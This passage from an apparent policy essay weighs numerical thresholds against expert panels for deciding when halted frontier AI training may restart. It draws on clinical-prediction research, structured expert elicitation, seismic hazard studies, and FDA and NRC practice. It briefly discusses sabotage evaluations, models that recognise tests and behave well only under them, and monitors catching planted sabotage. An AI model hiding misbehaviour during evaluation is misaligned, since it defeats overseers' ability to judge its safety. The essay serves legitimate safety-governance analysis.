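A purpose clause depends on somebody noticing that the evaluation has stopped working, and the panel clause leaves the whole question of safety to nine specialists. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

### Experts against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting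 failure, and they left many cases undecided.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove later collected 136 such studies, on predictions ranging from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. He and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were roughly tied. Grove, Zald and colleagues reported in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

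In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Training and experience made little difference to their accuracy, so a more senior panel won't necessarily judge better.

The experts were weak mostly at combining information, and they could still be useful for collecting it. In a 1941 study by Wittman, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A scale made the same predictions by adding up 30 weighted ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination. Some of the ratings were very subjective, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment. The scale was right for about 81% of the patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Similarly, under a treaty, specialists could rate each part of a safety case, and a fixed formula could combine their ratings.

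Meehl accepted overriding a formula in one kind of case, when someone learns a fact that is too rare for the formula to include but is easy to verify and almost certain to decide the outcome. For example, if a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, anyone would ignore it after learning that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast.

Grove and Meehl warn against treating every unusual fact as a broken leg. Experts don't beat formulas overall, as they would if their overrides were usually right. Some overrides may still be good, mixed in with the many cases where experts weighed the ordinary facts badly. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest a high threshold for overriding a formula, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

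Proof that a developer had stolen the secret sabotage trials would justify overriding the numerical clause, because the parties could verify the theft and the model's pass would clearly be worthless. A specialist's feeling that the model's answers sound evasive would not be enough.

### Why a restart is a harder case

The studies compared experts with formulas on many cases of the same kind, and researchers could check the outcomes. Nobody has checked a sabotage score against what happened after a series of frontier training runs. Grove and Meehl concede that people can't use a validated formula they don't have. Their results are a good reason to prefer a tested formula to an expert, but a much weaker reason to prefer an untested pass mark.

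Goodhart's law is also a bigger problem for the numerical clause than it was for Burgess's count, because developers can change a sabotage score, whereas offenders couldn't change how many crimes they had already committed.

Grove and Meehl argue that statistics matter even in unique cases. A patient considering a risky operation wants to know how many people die from it, even though no other patient is exactly like them. This is a good reply to supporters of panels who might say that statistics don't apply to the first restart because it would be unique. But a surgeon can count earlier patients, and with AI it isn't clear what to count. Someone who counts all past training runs will estimate a very small chance of catastrophe, while someone who counts only runs that produced systems far more capable than people has no cases to count.

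The finding that experts gave facts the wrong weights, and applied those weights inconsistently from one case to the next, probably does carry over. Nine specialists reading a long safety case could easily do the same.

### How experts have forecast AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with proven forecasting records, what they expect to happen. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. That was about five years early, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

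A second survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half. The longest such horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was more than four-fifths of the predicted increase, with over seven months of the year left.

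The same experts forecast that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, if it comes before 2100, but nobody can score that forecast yet. The definition they used was demanding and required AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey of predictions for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, expected benchmark scores to rise somewhat faster than they did.

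A panel that underestimates progress may approve a run because it expects a less capable model than the developer will get. But predicting a model's abilities is a different task from judging whether it is safe, and there is no comparable record of experts' judgments about safety.

The experts also disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A panel's answer could therefore depend heavily on which nine people the parties appoint.

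### Delphi and IDEA

Structured expert elicitation uses rules written beforehand to obtain, score and combine experts' probability judgments. It therefore falls between a fixed formula and an open discussion.

In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately and give their reasons. A mediator sends them a summary of the answers, usually without names. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds. This lets experts learn from each other without having to agree with the most senior member of the group.

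The IDEA protocol is a form of structured elicitation with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the evidence and make private estimates, then discuss their differences. They then make second private estimates, which an analyst combines. The discussion helps to find misunderstandings. If one expert assumed the new model would have internet access and another assumed it wouldn't, they can settle the point before estimating again.

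Under IDEA, experts give four numbers for each question. Asked how many of 1,000 sabotage trials a new model will fail, an expert might give a lowest plausible number of 2, a highest of 20, a best guess of 6, and 80% confidence that the answer lies between 2 and 20. Asking for the limits before the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people often give too narrow a range when asked for one they are 90% sure of.

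The wording of the question also matters. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on its expert panel after a critic, titotal, found an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgments. A treaty should ask specialists for the chance that a training run will cause a catastrophe, rather than the chance that most specialists will consider it safe, which is a different quantity and perhaps much easier to predict.

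### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA improve the conditions in which experts judge, but they don't show which experts judge well. Roger Cooke's classical model tests this with seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or will learn them later. For example, a volcanologist might estimate how much ash fell at a site that a colleague has measured but not yet reported.

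For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 seed questions, the true answers should fall in these intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

Calibration measures how well the actual counts fit these expectations. If pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i and sᵢ is the actual share, then for N questions

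calibration = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

The sum measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones. The formula turns this into roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. (χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for this kind of test.)

An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so too many answers fall outside them. If the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, each actual share is 0.25, and the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.511. Multiplying by 2N, which is 40, gives 20.4, and the chance of a larger value is about 0.00014.

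| Answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Expert's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | As expected |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | Perhaps slightly too wide |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | Perhaps slightly too narrow |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | Probably too narrow |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | Much too narrow |

Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. Let rᵢ be the share of the whole plausible range that interval i covers. The information on one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). For a quantity between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, while one who answers 10, 40 and 90 scores 0.07.

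An expert's performance weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose the expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 has an information score of 0.5, and the overconfident expert has a score of 2. The overconfident expert would get about 1/1,800 of the other's weight, despite being four times as informative. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

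### Whether performance weights help

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. On average, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

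When Colson and Cooke scored the combined forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights, performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies. That test is too easy because the weights already reflect the answers, so they used cross-validation. With ten seed questions, for example, they would set the weights from eight, score the combined forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs.

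Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a result would be about 0.001. Their average advantage was smaller, though, with a combined score 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times in the easier test.

The advantage of performance weights also came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they roughly doubled the information score but lowered the calibration score by about a quarter. Cooke's measure multiplies the two, so performance weights score higher overall. Treaty parties who mainly fear a rare catastrophe might prefer better calibration to narrower ranges, because a wide range that includes the catastrophe is better for them than a narrow one that leaves it out.

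Other researchers have found weaker results. Clemen held back one seed question at a time in 14 earlier studies, and performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the sample to 40. Cooke replies that holding back one question is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight when the expert is tested on it. He is right about the bias, but he is defending his own method. Colson and Cooke also say that different researchers' computer programs have produced inconsistent results.

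None of these tests measures how well experts judge the questions a study is meant to answer. Studies rely on expert judgment for those questions because nobody can observe the answers, so researchers usually can't check whether people who did well on the seed questions also did better on the real ones.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

Designers of nuclear plants need to know how strongly the ground might shake. In much of the central and eastern United States, large earthquakes are too rare to estimate this from past measurements. In the 1980s, two major studies used experts to estimate the earthquake danger to nuclear sites in the region. Their results differed significantly, and the experts within each study also disagreed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee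 (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts.

The committee's process has four levels, with Level 4 the most complex and expensive. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) focus particularly on Level 3. A Level 3 study separates jobs that a single panel would normally combine. Resource experts explain the available data. Proponent experts argue for particular models of how earthquakes start or how shaking travels. A technical integration team, which is supposed to be impartial, evaluates the competing models and decides how much weight to give each. A separate peer review panel follows the work throughout and checks both the science and the procedure.

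There are three main workshops. The first is for identifying the most important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents present their models and others question them. The integration team then builds a draft model and calculates preliminary results. The third workshop is for examining these results and which assumptions affect them most. The team then finishes its model and documents its reasons.

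The team aims to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations, so it doesn't have to choose one. Suppose the yearly chance of dangerous shaking is 1 in 10,000 under one defensible model and 1 in 100,000 under another. If the team gives the first a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7, the weighted average is 3.7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 27,000. Most of this comes from the model the team considers less likely, which a majority vote would have discarded.

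Experts use judgment to estimate the probabilities, and designers can then use a fixed procedure to turn those estimates into the shaking that the plant must withstand. Engineers have used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, which suggests that it can work under different regulators. NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study of how a site's local ground affects shaking.

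Seismologists have advantages that an AI panel would lack. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so seismologists can learn something about large ones by measuring the many small ones. No such pattern connects small acts of sabotage by a model with a catastrophe. Earthquakes also don't change when they are measured, as a model might. Separating the jobs would still be useful, because a developer's staff could argue for the safety of their training run as proponents without also helping to judge the arguments.

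### Elicitation in AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods to connect benchmark scores with real harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. Experts estimated how a model's results on the exercises would affect the probability of success in one part of a cyberattack. Evaluators could then use those estimates to convert a new model's score into a rough probability. The work is a preliminary demonstration, and the paper suggests improving it with more participants, longer discussion and extra rounds.

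In December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* presented a larger method, which divides a harmful scenario into steps, each with its own probability. For five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task, experts estimate how a model at that level would change each step. They follow the IDEA protocol, in which they make private estimates, discuss them, and then make a second round of private estimates.

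*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work structured elicitation takes. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses has ten risk factors. An expert has to judge each factor at five capability levels, which makes 50 cases, and give four numbers per case. That is 200 numbers in a single round, plus written reasons. To reduce the load, the researchers skipped factors with a probability of at least 85% without AI.

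*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, says that few people understand both AI development and the areas where AI could do harm, and that elicitation is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes one response, a Delphi process in which language models replace both the expert panel and the mediator. Each panelist gets a different persona. Researchers can rerun the process after changing one piece of evidence, which would be impossible with people because they would remember their first answers.

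For a restart decision, this seems useful mainly as a check on the human panel. Nine personas of one language model may share the same blind spots, and using a model trained by the applicant would create an obvious conflict of interest. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus were still beating individual AI forecasters in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), although the AI forecasters were steadily improving.

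All the human studies above concern misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Attackers and defenders already exist, so experts can reason from real attacks. They have much less evidence about whether a model more capable than any so far will pursue aims of its own.

### The shortage of seed questions

Cooke's method needs perhaps 10 or 20 seed questions about alignment, and good ones are scarce. Each must have an answer that the analyst knows for certain and the specialists don't know, and answering it must take the same skill as judging a frontier model. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, doesn't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

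Researchers could test experts' judgment with some questions about small models deliberately trained to misbehave. A specialist might estimate how many of 500 planted acts of sabotage a monitor will catch, and the answer would be available within days. But specialists who are good at judging planted faults may not be as good at judging a frontier model.

Short-run predictions about new models are probably the best substitute. Before a release, specialists could predict how often the model will fail a sabotage evaluation, how well it will recognise that it is being tested, or how long outside testers will need to get past its safeguards. The survey that the Planned Obsolescence author took already included four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework and five about benchmarks.

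These questions concern real models, but a specialist can score well on them for the wrong reason. If a model behaves well because it recognises the sabotage evaluation, a specialist who believes the model is perfectly safe and predicts no failures will still get a good calibration score. Some questions should therefore be about problems discovered after release, such as how many serious incidents a developer will report in the first six months.

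A halt would make new seed questions harder to find, because developers would stop releasing more capable models. The parties would have to draw questions from smaller models that the treaty still allows, or from new tests of old models. They could save some questions by recording specialists' predictions before the halt begins. Developers' confidential incident records are another possible source, as long as nobody on the panel has seen them.

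It is also unclear whether skill at short-run prediction carries over to catastrophic risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to consider long-term dangers to humanity, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives no reason to prefer either group's views on the long-term dangers, but it suggests that a panel could include good forecasters from outside the field without losing much accuracy on short-run questions.

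Twenty seed questions are too few to test very small probabilities. Under the fuller panel clause, specialists judge whether a run has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a specialist gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated events and 3% of them actually happen, an analyst would need about 260 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at 5% significance. Twenty questions can therefore identify specialists whose ranges are far too narrow, but they can't show that events a specialist rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time.

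### From a probability to a decision

The 1% limit in the fuller panel clause follows from the earlier formula for expected loss if a wrongful resumption is 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay. To apply the limit, the parties have to combine the specialists' nine estimates into one probability. Suppose the estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 10%.

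| How the treaty combines the estimates | Result | May training restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of nine must be below 1% | Seven are | Yes |
| Median | 0.5% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.55% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.6% | No |
| Performance weights, with none for the specialist who said 10% and equal weights for the rest | 0.58% | Yes |
| Performance weights, with 20% for that specialist and equal weights for the rest | 2.5% | No |

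The same nine judgments can lead to either decision depending on how they are combined, so the treaty has to specify the method before anyone sees the estimates. Otherwise, whoever chooses the method will in effect decide whether training restarts.

The arithmetic mean fits the formula best. If the parties think each specialist is equally likely to be right, the expected loss from restarting is the average of the nine probabilities multiplied by the loss from a wrongful resumption. The median does not reflect how high the highest estimates are, although those estimates account for most of the expected loss. Colson and Cooke also warn against methods that concentrate on the area where experts agree. One common method, averaging the experts' quantiles, was so overconfident that statistical tests rejected it at the 5% level in 18 of their 33 studies.

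However, the arithmetic mean lets one specialist block a restart. Anyone who says 9% or more keeps the average at 1% or above, whatever the other eight say. A state that wants to prolong the halt could appoint someone to do this. Seed questions wouldn't expose that person, who could answer them honestly and exaggerate only on the real question. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates would bring the average down to 0.64% and let training restart. But it would also discard the 10% estimate if that specialist had noticed a real danger the others had missed.

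The discussion round in IDEA offers some protection against both problems. If the specialist who said 10% has found, for example, that the overseers' log doesn't record one type of action, the other eight can check the log and raise their own estimates in the second round. If the specialist can't give a reason that convinces anyone else, the published record will show that too.

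## How drug and nuclear regulators use numbers and judgment

American drug and nuclear regulators have combined numbers with expert judgment for decades. In both fields, a company asks permission to do something that could kill people and supplies most of the evidence itself. Numbers have a real influence on decisions in both systems, but less than people tend to think.

### Two trials for a new drug

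Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" of this. The legal definition, which FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes in full, sets no numerical threshold. It requires well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect.

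The FDA (2015) told its advisers that it had interpreted the wording and history of the law as requiring at least two trials, each convincing on its own. According to Held (2023), this usually means two independent trials that are each significant at a one-sided level of 0.025.

That level is the same as the familiar two-sided 0.05. If a drug does nothing, chance will produce a significant difference between treated and untreated patients in 5% of trials, and half of those differences will favour the drug. So a useless drug passes a single trial 1 time in 40, and passes both of two trials 1 time in 1,600.

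The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only if the company runs just two trials. The antidepressant gepirone had 12 short-term trials, and the FDA and the company agreed that two were positive. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least two of 12 trials are positive is 3.5%, or about 1 in 29. Both sides set aside three trials as uninformative, and with nine trials the chance is 2%.

The FDA and the company developing gepirone disagreed about how to count some of the drug's other trials. When a new antidepressant and an established one both fail to beat a placebo, the FDA calls the trial "failed", because it may have been unable to detect any drug's effect. If only the established drug works, the trial is "negative", which is worse for the new drug. FDA reviewers reanalysed four gepirone trials on a different depression scale and moved three of them from failed to negative, and the company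 objected. The law doesn't say how to treat either kind. The FDA rejected gepirone three times before approving it, according to RAPS's *Study finds variation in evidence for FDA approval*, so even a convention as simple as "two positive trials" led to years of argument over the drug.

The FDA can still reject a drug that meets the convention, because it also has to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter to patients and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

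### The move towards one trial

In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. The agency did so more and more often. Kaplan (2026) reviewed new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

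In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders tried to make this official. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default. They accept that far fewer useless drugs pass two trials than one, but argue that this protection mattered more when companies tested substances they barely understood. Researchers can now often show how a drug works, and a second trial may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

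Whether they are right depends heavily on how many of the drugs that reach a trial work. Suppose each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

If half of the drugs tested work, one trial may well be enough. If only a tenth do, one in five drugs that pass a single trial does not work. But requiring a second trial raises the share of working drugs that fail from 10% to 19%.

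The policy's status soon became unclear. Former FDA officials criticised how it was made and announced (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Both leaders left the agency within months. In June the FDA issued draft guidance that treats one trial as a normal route to approval, and lawyers have interpreted it in different ways. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance For Drugs* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't make one trial the default. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. By December the agency had another acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

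The draft also makes the significance level adjustable. The FDA may demand a stricter level than 0.025 when there is little prior reason to think a drug works, and may accept a looser one for a deadly disease with no treatment, because people would die during a delay. The parties to a halt would face the same trade-off between acting too early and waiting too long. The FDA settles it drug by drug, so 0.025, its best-known number, is now a starting point for negotiation.

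### Aducanumab

In 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, which removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in 2019 when an early analysis predicted they would fail. With later data included, patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but in ENGAGE they did slightly worse than the placebo group.

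The FDA has often brought in outside specialists for hard cases like this. Its advisory committees discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the votes don't bind the agency. Under the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), the 11 voting members could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen’s Alzheimer’s Treatment* and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported the results of the November meeting.

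| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without ENGAGE, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial give supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to rely on EMERGE as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

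On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The surrogate was the reduction in plaque, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to predict a slower decline. The committee had voted on whether the drug affected the disease's biology, but the FDA never asked it to vote on whether removing plaque would help patients. In a memo to the committee's chairman that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) called the committee's input "invaluable", but three members resigned after the approval.

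In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for aducanumab mainly to patients in clinical trials, and few people received it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit. The company attributed the decision to its priorities, not to safety or effectiveness. Trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since found a modest slowing of decline, which gives the plaque measure some support, but with the confirmatory trial ended, nobody will learn whether aducanumab itself worked.

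Both the two-trial convention and the expert panel's advice favored refusing the drug. The FDA could still approve it because it had the power to set both aside and choose a different measure after the results were in. Treaty drafters worried about pressure to restart AI training should pay at least as much attention to that power as to the choice between a numerical threshold and an expert panel.

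### How often the FDA follows its committees

Aducanumab was unusual. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. In 298 of them, they could compare a vote with what the FDA later did, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. (One of the researchers, Aaron Kesselheim, was among the three who resigned over aducanumab.)

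The FDA followed favourable committee votes more often than unfavourable ones. By late 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 they had voted against. An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, seems to show the opposite. It covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports that the FDA departed from the committee in 22% of them, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases.

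Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when their follow-up periods match. Zhang and colleagues counted what the FDA had done within a year. In the later study, one year after the votes, the FDA had disagreed with its committees on 30 new drugs and had been stricter on 22 of them (73%). It later approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with more of those the committees had opposed. The median wait for drugs approved after a negative vote was 700 days. Companies often had new evidence by then, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review it.

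If a treaty panel only advised, its refusal might similarly just delay a training run by about two years. A developer could return with new evidence, some of it good, and officials could approve the run without consulting the panel again. The fuller panel clause prevents this by sending every new application back to the specialists.

The 88% is also weaker evidence of the committees' influence than it looks. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may be predicting what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may set up meetings to favour the answer it wants. The FDA chooses when to consult, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but 18 in 2021. It also chooses many of the voters. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the members at 88 meetings were temporary appointees. The temporary members' majority vote agreed with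 the FDA in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### The nuclear safety goals

Drug regulators can count how many patients die or recover in a trial, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to regulate accidents that it hopes never happen. In 1986 it published a policy statement on how safe nuclear plants should be, with two numerical objectives. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

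Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the first objective allows about 5 in 10 million. Engineers can't design a pump to meet a figure like that, so the NRC also uses two figures for accidents at the reactor itself. Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

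Multiplying the yearly frequency of a large release by the chance that it kills an average close neighbour gives that neighbour's yearly risk of death from such releases. If a large release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years and the chance of death is 5%, the risk is 5 in 10 million, which equals the limit in the first objective. If such a release is less deadly than that, a plant that meets the release figure also meets the objective.

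Engineers calculate the core damage figure with a method called probabilistic risk assessment, because confirming it by observation would take too long. By the 3/n calculation, it would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, or 300 years with 100 reactors. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and trace each one through the equipment that might stop it. For example, if a plant loses its outside power once in 30 years, all its backup generators fail in 1 of 1,000 such outages, and workers fail to restore power in time in 1 of 10 of those cases, this sequence damages the core about once in 300,000 years. Engineers add the frequencies of all the sequences to get the total for the plant.

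Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of multiplication in software, and nuclear engineers have the same difficulty when one fault disables several generators. Nuclear engineers have much better data for dealing with it, because plants test their generators regularly and decades of records show how often they fail, alone and together. Where there are too few records, as with large earthquakes, the NRC accepts structured expert judgment through the SSHAC process.

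The total is still uncertain. The first big American study of this kind, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism for understating its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC never made the safety goals a pass mark for licences. Its clearest account of how to use the figures is Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, which covers proposed changes to a plant's approved design or operation. For example, an owner might want to keep a backup generator out of service for 14 days for repairs when the licence allows three. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the yearly frequency of core damage.

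| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC normally treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A small increase only gets the request considered. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the owner asks for an exemption, and the owner must monitor its effects afterwards. Two further conditions protect against mistakes in the calculation. The plant must keep adequate safety margins, meaning that parts can withstand more than engineers expect them to face. It must also keep several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that a reactor still has a containment building even if everyone believes the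 core will never melt.

The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" to distinguish it from a "risk-based" one, in which the calculated risk alone would determine the decision. Its reviewers can refuse a change that removes a whole layer of protection even if the calculated risk is tiny, because the calculation covers only the accidents that somebody thought of. The numerical clause for resuming AI training also covers only the risks that somebody thought of, and it has no second layer of protection against the others.

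### Vogtle Unit 3

The NRC comes closest to the numerical clause when it decides whether a finished reactor can start. It used to issue separate licences to build and run a plant, so opponents could challenge the plant's safety again after the owner had spent billions. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was ready in 1986 but didn't receive its full-power licence until 1990, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans.

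Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion that the NRC approves before construction. A criterion might give the pressure that a vessel must withstand or the time a valve may take to close. Section 52.103(g) of the NRC's regulations bars the reactor from operating until the Commission finds that the plant has met the acceptance criteria. Someone who wants a hearing at that point has to show that a criterion has not been or won't be met and what the danger would be, because it is too late to argue that nuclear power is unsafe in general.

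Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. It received its combined licence in February 2012, and the NRC made the finding in August 2022, after the company reported all 398 items complete. The reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. The delays came mostly from construction, and the company knew throughout what it had to show.

People still had to check the work. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that builders had run safety cables too close to other cables, so one fire might have disabled both a system and its backup. The company had to redo a lot of the wiring. The criteria could also change after the result was known. When one wall turned out to stand closer to the next building than the licence allowed, the company asked for a smaller required gap and supplied an earthquake analysis. The NRC agreed, and the correction was reasonable.

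The 398 items at Vogtle showed that the company had built what the NRC approved, not that the reactor's design was safe. NRC specialists had spent years reviewing the design, relying heavily on judgment, and had approved it before construction began. No regulator has ever approved a design for a safe frontier model, so the numerical clause for restarting AI training would have to show both that the design is safe and that the developer followed it.

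### What frontier training has and lacks

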